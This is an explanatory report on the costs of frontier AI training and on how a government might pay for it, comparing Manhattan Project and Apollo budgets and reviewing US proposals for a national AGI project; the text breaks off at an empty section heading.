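# State funding of frontier AI training runs

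## What a frontier training run costs and who pays for it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Each run for a "frontier" model, one of the most capable of its day, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few companies attempt them. These companies, and the divisions of larger firms that do the same work, are called AI labs. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind.

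Nearly all frontier training is privately funded. A government that wanted to pay instead could set up a state project or offer a subsidy. In a state project, the government pays for, directs and controls the training, regardless of who employs the staff. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the atomic bomb. A subsidy is public support that lowers a private company's costs or risks and leaves the company in charge, as the United States has done with chip factories. The cost of either depends on what goes into a training run and on how much a lab has to spend before and after it.

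### What a training run consumes

A model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A program gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Developers later adjust the same parameters using worked examples and scored attempts at problems in mathematics or programming.

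The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. IFP, a think tank in Washington, put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 21 billion petaFLOP, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do that many. Labs finish in months by spreading the work over tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and count it in operations, chips or money.

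Outsiders can roughly estimate the cost of training a later model by multiplying the number of chips, the training time and the rental price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Those figures give a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. The actual cost is probably well inside that range, but outsiders seldom get a more precise estimate because labs rarely publish the details.

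Chips are the largest expense, followed by research staff. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, calculated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47–67% of the total, research staff (including their equity) for 29–49%, and energy for only 2–6%. The breakdown doesn't list data separately. Power is cheap relative to chips but hard to get in large amounts. Gemini Ultra needed an estimated 35 megawatts, and the industry now prices data centres by the gigawatt, which is almost thirty times as much.

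Costs have risen because labs found that models improve fairly predictably with more compute and data, so they used more of both in each generation. Part of the increase in compute came from better chips, but the rest required buying more chips. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, Epoch AI studied 500 large AI systems and found that the number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Together, these rates double a system's computing power about every nine months.

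An outside estimate cited by Fortune (2024) put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 3.1), and projected runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected faster growth, with billion-dollar models in 2024 and perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025.

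For single runs, that forecast was too early, as far as outsiders can tell. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) still puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The real record may be higher, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading labs' unpublished runs after early 2025. The estimate also depends on the method. Poleg counts chip wear and electricity, whereas Cottier and colleagues found that pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives about twice as much.

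### The final run and the research around it

The total that labs spend on compute has grown much faster than the known cost of any single run, mainly because most of the money goes to other work. Before the "final" run, which produces the model it releases, a lab runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data, tests ideas that fail and trains models that nobody outside the lab will ever use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D). Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese labs that had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong. The last column below is calculated from the shares of spending.

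| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

All of these percentages are approximate. OpenAI's total comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. The Chinese totals are more certain, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations and assumed chip prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models; without that family, it drops to about 12%. Still, all three estimates support the same conclusion, even though the companies differ more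 than thirtyfold in size.

If a government paid $500 million for one final training run, someone else would have to fund about $4.7 billion of supporting compute at OpenAI's 2024 ratio. Without that compute, there would be no tested recipe for the run to follow. The government would own one model, and each later model would need a new round of experiments. The annual research budget is therefore a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier than the price of any single run.

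A state could in principle spend less by following the leading labs. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumour, and that a follower can train on the output of a better model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, using more than 13 million exchanges. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive. The saving is available only to a state that is willing to stay behind the leaders. A government that hired or took over an existing lab would inherit the lab's past experiments but would still have to pay for new ones.

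### What the labs and their suppliers spend now

Spending has grown so quickly that figures from 2024 are now useful mainly for showing proportions, not current amounts. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

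These totals include inference, the computation that answers customers' questions once a model is finished. A state project with no customers would need much less of it. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else, so R&D took about 60% of the compute spending. R&D's share at OpenAI in 2024 was closer to three-quarters. If OpenAI's split in 2026 is similar to either of these, its R&D compute for the year would cost $30 billion or more. This estimate is rough, and the true figure may be lower if rising sales have shifted compute towards customers, but it indicates how much spending a state project would have to match each year.

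Most labs rent their compute, but a government that wanted to own its machines would have to pay for construction up front. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over the life of the equipment, that comes to about $8.5 billion a year. The annual figure rises to $13 billion if the servers need replacing after three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The government would have to keep buying new chips for as long as it ran the data centre. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the cost of construction at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or closer to $30 billion per gigawatt if power for cooling and other overheads is counted too. OpenAI was renting a total of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Building that much capacity would cost about $57 billion at the lower price.

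Those 1.9 gigawatts powered a mix of chips with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by then. The five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and Elon Musk's xAI) probably used less than half of the computing power in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI.

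Total capital spending on AI chips and data centres is a poor measure of what training costs, because it builds capacity for the whole industry over several years. Epoch AI expected it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP and a far larger share than the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives nearly $700 billion for the largest cloud companies. A government looking for chips, power and builders would be bidding against this spending.

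Arriving late in that market is costly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from the company's amended share-sale documents. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% by May. A state project in a hurry would also lack long-term contracts, unless it took over someone else's.

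### Who supplies the money

Customers now cover a large part of the bill, but how much differs a good deal between the two leading independent labs. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), which means it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it received from customers.

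Investors fill the gap and have also funded very large reserves. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026. One round in May raised $65 billion. The public share sale the company filed for in October could raise another $100 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

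The reserves look less excessive next to Anthropic's spending commitments. By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion on Google's cloud service. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it owes that money even if it has no use for the machines.

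The other parties to those contracts are cloud companies, which buy the chips, put up the buildings and recover the cost in rent. This is why Anthropic could run its business in the first half of 2026 with only $482 million of its own capital spending. Much of a lab's budget goes to these companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Labs even rent from rivals, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for its first large data centre in Memphis and part of the second.

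Lenders also help fund the cloud companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Whether labs will ever need state funding depends partly on whether private finance can sustain this spending.

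Funding a lab does not automatically give the funder control of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". After the public sale, the company's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single share that carries no claim on profits, and a trust with no financial interest will elect most of the board. A government that invested on the same terms as the partners would risk its money without gaining any say over the models.

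### How a state can pay

Governments have seven main ways to fund training. They differ in who controls the model and who bears the loss if it performs worse than expected or the company fails.

- A state that owns the computers and runs the training itself bears the whole loss and controls the model.
- Under a contract to train a model to order, taxpayers bear the loss up to the agreed price, the company bears any overrun if that price is fixed, and the terms settle who controls the model.
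- With a grant, taxpayers lose the sum they gave, the company's investors lose the rest, and the company controls the model.
- A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a set share of what it invests, so the treasury is out of pocket by that share whatever happens, investors bear the remainder, and the company controls the model.
- With a loan guarantee, a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, shareholders lose first and taxpayers cover the guaranteed debt, while the company controls the model as long as it stays solvent.
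- A state that buys shares loses money alongside the other shareholders and has as much control over the model as its votes give it, which may be none.
- In an advance purchase, where the state agrees to buy a model's services before they exist, the company bears the loss if it fails to deliver, the state bears it if the services prove worth less than the price, and the company controls the model.

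Direct government ownership always makes a training run a state project. A contract does so when the government directs the work and keeps control of the results. Grants, tax credits and loan guarantees are subsidies. In practice, they tend to help pay for a building or a stock of chips, which the company can then use for whatever runs it likes.

The effect of a subsidy depends heavily on how much private money is already in the field. A 10% tax credit on a $38 billion data centre costs the treasury $3.8 billion even if the company would have built it anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for investment that happens only because of public money, and it is hard to demonstrate in an industry that was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A loan guarantee for the same data centre may need little cash at signing, but the government has to pay if the borrower fails,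 and by then the chips that secured the loan may be several years old.

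## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo were paid for

People who propose a state AI project often cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the American programme that put astronauts on the Moon. In both, the government set the goal, paid for the work and owned the result, while private companies did most of the building. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, compares their costs.

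| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Total cost in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Apollo cost over four times as much in total as the Manhattan Project, but at their peaks the two programmes took about the same share of the economy. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives a peak of 0.8% for the Apollo years because it counts all of NASA's spending at the time.

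### The bomb: from $6,000 to $2.2 billion

The federal government first funded atomic research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official Department of Energy history. The money went towards graphite and uranium for experiments by the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University. Private foundations still paid for most work in the field. Few people expected a weapon soon, and Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

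In July 1941 a British report estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime science office, took the findings to President Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether the country could build a bomb and at what cost, but to come back to him before starting production. He said he could find a way to pay for it. In November a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt sent Bush a handwritten note of approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

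The hard part was producing the fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that explodes. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so ordinary chemical methods can't separate it. By May 1942 there were four candidate methods. Three separated uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, spinning it in centrifuges, or bending streams of uranium atoms with magnets. The fourth used a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Bush's scientific advisers couldn't tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four.

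In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose test models kept failing from vibration, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first. On 1 December the chemical company DuPont received instructions to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day Fermi's team, by then in Chicago, achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the whole plan on 28 December, based on a report that itemised $500 million of spending. The project later added a small plant for another separation method, which government advisers had in 1940 judged not worth pursuing.

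Bush had already handed the construction work to the Army Corps of Engineers, along with $54 million, or about 60% of the proposed budget for 1943. About $30 million stayed with university research and pilot studies. Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge in September 1942. He had to win over DuPont, whose managers thought there was little chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945. The company eventually accepted a contract that reimbursed its costs and added a fee of one dollar, and the government kept the plants and the patents. Other industrial contractors also worked for their costs plus a fixed fee, usually a larger one. Under such contracts the taxpayer pays for every overrun, but no company could have quoted a sensible fixed price for a kind of plant nobody had built before. The overruns were large. The Congressional Research Service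 gives an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the final bill.

Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who searched the records, says officials at first drew on funds that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the general budget of the Corps of Engineers. By 1944 the project had outgrown these funds. Bush and Secretary of War Henry Stimson met House leaders, together with General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and met a few senators separately. They asked for $800 million and for help in heading off questions. The money went into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight legislators knew its purpose.

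Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found nobody who had asked about the item. A few people did get suspicious. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating government waste, raised the matter with Stimson, who asked for his trust. Albert Engel, a congressman who paid for his own trips to look for waste at army sites, kept asking to see Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until Roosevelt gave in.

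Oak Ridge accounted for 63% of the Manhattan Project's spending. The dollar amounts below are not adjusted for inflation and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The percentages come from Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

| Site or purpose | Spending to the end of 1945 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge (uranium-235) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
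| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapon, dominates popular accounts of the Manhattan Project but received only 4% of the money. Nearly three-quarters of the project's spending went on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off purchases, and the rest went on operations. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than research. He makes the same point about Germany, whose physicists were not very far behind in theory but never got as far as an industrial programme.

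AI development is also capital-intensive, but Cottier and colleagues found that research staff account for a much larger share of the cost. The cost categories don't match exactly, but a government that divided its budget as the Manhattan Project did would probably set aside too little for staff.

Brookings puts the peak of Manhattan Project spending in 1944 and the Congressional Research Service puts it in 1946, but the shares in the Service's own table, 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, fit only 1944. In that year both shares come to roughly $0.9 billion, or two-fifths of the project's total cost. By 1946 federal spending had fallen to about $55 billion, and 1% of that was only a quarter of a percent of GDP.

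### Apollo: an open budget and private contractors

Congress funded Apollo through the ordinary budget. It decided to do so in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space and President Kennedy asked for the money in a public speech to both houses. NASA then had to defend its request every year, and newspapers reported the sums.

NASA managed the programme and bought most of the hardware. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket. North American also built the main spacecraft, which carried the crew to lunar orbit and back, and Grumman built the lander. As in the bomb project, most contracts paid the companies' costs plus a fee. The Saturn V cost $6.4 billion, the main spacecraft $3.7 billion and the lander $2.2 billion, together nearly two-thirds of Apollo's budget. Flight operations cost $1.6 billion.

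Apollo's spending peaked early because development cost so much more than flying. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to fiscal year 1966, three years before the first landing, when Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. That $4.5 billion would be about 0.6% of GDP, while Berg and Ho's 0.8% fits the $5.9 billion that NASA actually spent that year. The landing in July 1969 beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, which removed the main political reason to continue. Congress had never promised to pay for anything beyond the original goal, and few voters were now asking for more. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

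### How well the comparison with AI holds

A state AI project would not stand out for its size the way the Manhattan Project did. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, as a share of GDP, would equal about $122 billion today. Private companies are already spending several times that each year on AI chips and data centres. The more important differences are who buys the product, when the work ends, who already has the expertise and what an outsider could steal.

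The government was the only customer for both the bomb and the Moon landings. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who argued in 2010 that neither programme needed large numbers of people and firms to adopt a new technology. Energy research did, and the Congressional Research Service's comparison treats it as a cautionary case. Washington spent $118 billion on it between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars, more than it spent on Apollo, with generally less impressive results. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, for example, backed large plants that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices fell and it lost political support.

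AI doesn't fit the energy case well either, because the labs already have paying customers. A government that took over a lab would have to either run a large consumer and business service, which neither Groves nor NASA had to do, or give up the revenue that now covers much of the cost. A project that trained models only for defence or public research would be closer to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, because the state would be the only customer and taxpayers would cover the whole cost.

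Both precedents also had a clear end point. A test in the desert showed that the bomb worked, and everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon. The usual goal for a state AI project is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and researchers have no agreed test for it. Being at the frontier is a moving goal, since a leading model stops leading when a rival releases a better one. Apollo's history suggests that if Congress funded a project on the promise of one achievement, the money might disappear once the project succeeded, just when the chips needed replacing.

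The Manhattan Project offers some precedent for open-ended spending, because most of its money went into a system for making fissile material that a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over after the war and kept running. But AI servers need replacing far sooner than the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which stayed useful for decades.

The comparison is weakest on expertise. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment in AI are all private. In 1942 no company sold fissile material, and the physicists who understood it worked mostly at universities that couldn't have afforded the plants. The government had no rival bidders for the work then, but it would today. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean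 Ball predicts that top engineers who are told to live in rural North Dakota will join a startup instead.

The DuPont contract would be hard to repeat for the same reason. DuPont could hand over its plants and patents for a dollar because plutonium had nothing to do with its normal business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make their living from their models. Either company would presumably want a very large payment, or a guarantee that it could keep selling to the public, before agreeing to similar terms.

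Private ownership also makes frontier training harder to stop. The historian Adam Tooze argues that today's "political economy" sets AI apart from the bomb. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Roosevelt could have cancelled it and lost only what the government had spent. A president who halted frontier training now would have to confront shareholders, lenders and the cloud companies that hold long contracts with the labs.

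*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether and compares AI to electricity, steel and computing. Every army depends on these, yet private firms developed them and still mostly supply them, with the government as just another customer. A commenter replied that stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) and the methods that make training cheaper would give a rival the whole capability, whereas those industries have no comparable secret. That seems right, and it is a good argument for government involvement in security, but it doesn't show that the government has to pay for the training.

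### Secrecy then and now

The Manhattan Project was less secret than its reputation suggests. Investigators opened more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb while most of Congress still knew nothing about it. But the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949, partly because it had to build its own reactors and plants first.

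A stolen AI model would take much less work to use. The weights fit in a file that anyone with unrestricted access can copy, and a thief with enough chips can run the model straight away. According to AI Frontiers, protection against a state like China might involve guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection, checks on every component and constant monitoring of staff. Vetting alone could be a serious obstacle, since by some counts nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on securing model weights, is less pessimistic. He says most of a lab's staff could work normally, because only the small groups with direct access to the full weights would need the strictest rules.

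Hiding the money would probably be harder now. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* says that keeping such a project secret from Congress and the press "would be impossible today". Edmondson, who is less sure, told Statecraft that parts of the intelligence budget are still secret and that senior members of the relevant committees tend to keep quiet. But the $800 million of 1944 was more than a third of a percent of GDP. The same share now would be over $100 billion, about as much as the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies, and Congress would struggle to hide that under a vague budget heading.

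Secrecy kept the design from the enemy, but as Gosling explains, it also let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. He could pick sites, skip stages and pay for methods that might fail, and nobody outside a small circle could object. A publicly funded AI project would have to make these decisions in front of committees, competitors and local residents, much as NASA did.

### Gibbons's objection

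In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she sees one use for them. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI lab can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The comparison draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

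However, a nuclear weapon does its damage as soon as someone uses it, while a model does most of its damage later, when some of its many users use it for biological weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. Gibbons cites two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. She wants the US government to have the space and time to deal with these threats.

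The best reply is that organising AI development like the Manhattan Project could make sense even if AI turned out to be more like electricity than a bomb. Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" as one that the US government starts, that brings private AI resources together, and that spends a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peak. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* uses the phrase similarly, for an effort to mobilise public and private talent.

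This answers most of Gibbons's objection, but not the part about time. Groves organised the project around speed. He approved full-size plants before the research was finished, and Gosling describes the shutdowns and "endless troubleshooting" that followed. The fear of a German bomb justified the rush, although Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. A government that copied this approach for AI would give up the time Gibbons wants for dealing with the risks. Apollo's open budget is a better model for anyone who wants a project of that scale with more scrutiny, but Congress could cut the project every year.

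## Proposals for a US government AGI project

Recent proposals for an "AI Manhattan Project" have little in common apart from the name. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, wanted the government to learn what powerful models can do before companies sell them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take charge of the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A commission that advises Congress on China asked lawmakers to fund a race to AGI. Gladstone AI, a small firm that investigates AI and national security, studied how to protect such a project from spies. All four plans need public money, and none fully settles who would own the models.

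### From a testing programme to a wartime effort

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Hammond proposed that the government train models far larger than any company could profit from, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers could study them years before companies built them. Some runs would deliberately train models to misbehave. Others would produce models that are easier to understand but perform worse, which companies have little reason to build.

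Under Hammond's proposal, the riskiest training runs would take place only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. A threshold for the number of operations might determine which runs fell into this category. Companies training models slightly stronger than GPT-4 would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. Most commercial work could continue as before. Hammond also wanted to compel the heads of the leading labs to join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency.

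He thought several billion dollars would be enough, when the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $200 million. The same budget would now cover a month or two of OpenAI's spending on compute. A single $5 billion run would still be larger than any publicly known run, but somebody would also have to pay for the experiments leading up to it. The compulsory venture might avoid that expense by giving the government access to the companies' training methods.

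Aschenbrenner describes a much larger government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He expects Washington to react to AI as it did to Covid-19, when it ignored the danger for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a lab. Officials would then decide that a startup can't protect superintelligence from a foreign intelligence service and that no chief executive should command it.

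Aschenbrenner thinks the labs, the cloud companies and the government would probably form a joint venture through defence contracts, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the researchers wouldn't necessarily become government employees. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the safety commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power. He also wants Congress to act as a check on the project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

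Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the companies could sell civilian products once the immediate danger had passed, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers. Airliners and bombers are separate products, but the same AI model might draft a company's contracts and help design a weapon. Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether the joint venture or the government would own the weights. He acknowledges in a footnote that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and that his plan would leave far more in private hands.

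*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) sets out what Gladstone AI's founders think such a project would need, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces soldiers and constitutional lawyers. They want a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because existing ones rely on Chinese-made parts that China could use for spying or sabotage. The project would also work with intelligence agencies to disrupt rival projects abroad, under a chain of command similar to the one for nuclear weapons.

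Harris and Harris say the government may need to start building a one-gigawatt site within months. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that site would cost several times Hammond's whole budget, even without the extra security. They raise both nationalisation and research contracts as ways to involve the labs, and say the right arrangement isn't obvious. They also recommend security measures that the government could begin without starting a national project or paying for training.

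### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Leaders of both parties appoint its members, and its advice does not bind Congress. On 19 November 2024 the Commission issued 32 recommendations. It called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that this recommendation came first.

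The USCC's *Recommendations* proposes only two specific actions for the AGI project. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". The secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority under the rules for defence supplies.

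Officials would therefore get the contracting authority, and private companies would get most of the money. "Others" could include universities or government laboratories, but every recipient the Commission names is commercial. It doesn't mention a government-owned data centre or a merger of the labs. The DX rating would apply to goods, so it would directly affect suppliers, who would have to fill rated orders before ordinary ones. A lab with a government contract could use the rating to get equipment ahead of its competitors.

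This makes the recommendation a hybrid of a state project and a subsidy. If officials directed the training and kept control of the weights, the labs would be contractors in a state project, as DuPont was at Hanford. If the labs used the money to expand and kept their models, the funding would be a subsidy with a national goal. The Commission also refers to "acquiring" AGI, which could mean buying it from the first company to develop it. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

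The Commission defines AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. This is stricter than most definitions and closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. It would cause problems as the goal of a contract, because a company could deliver a model that transformed the economy and still not meet it.

The case for hurrying also depended on the claim that China was "racing towards AGI", as Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also advising the chief executive of the software company Palantir, put it to Reuters. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and that AGI is not their goal. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper by the Commission's own researchers, describes how Chinese manufacturers use open models to collect industrial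 data, with less and less need for the best chips. A larger American training run would do little to counter that approach.

### What the Commission asked for in 2025 and 2026

The Commission has not publicly repeated the request among its top priorities. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* contains 28 recommendations, ten of which the members marked as most important. The first on the list is a single agency for export controls and sanctions. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners behind that idea, complains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that decisions "languish" with mid-level officials in several departments. The Commission also wanted to end foreign sales of the most advanced chips and let foreign customers rent access to them through the cloud instead.

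The Commission's nine public priorities for 2025 do not include an AGI programme. The tenth is classified and concerns competition with China in advanced technology, so the Commission may have raised the subject again there.

The Commission's public requests for money were for other fields. It asked for "significant funding" for quantum computing, with a national goal for 2030, and for government loans, loan guarantees and long-term purchase commitments for biotechnology. It justified the biotechnology loans by pointing to a shortage of finance outside the drug industry. The leading AI labs had no comparable shortage, so the same argument is harder to apply to them, although the Commission didn't give that as a reason for leaving them out.

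The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's AI industry, from chips to models. The Commission's chair, Randall Schriver, and vice chair, Kuiken, are the two commissioners who discussed the AGI proposal with Axios (2025). Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report's 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI programme. The Commission now wants independent security checks and time-limited approvals before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, which would favour American chip buyers without the government paying for any chips.

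### Appropriations and multiyear contracts

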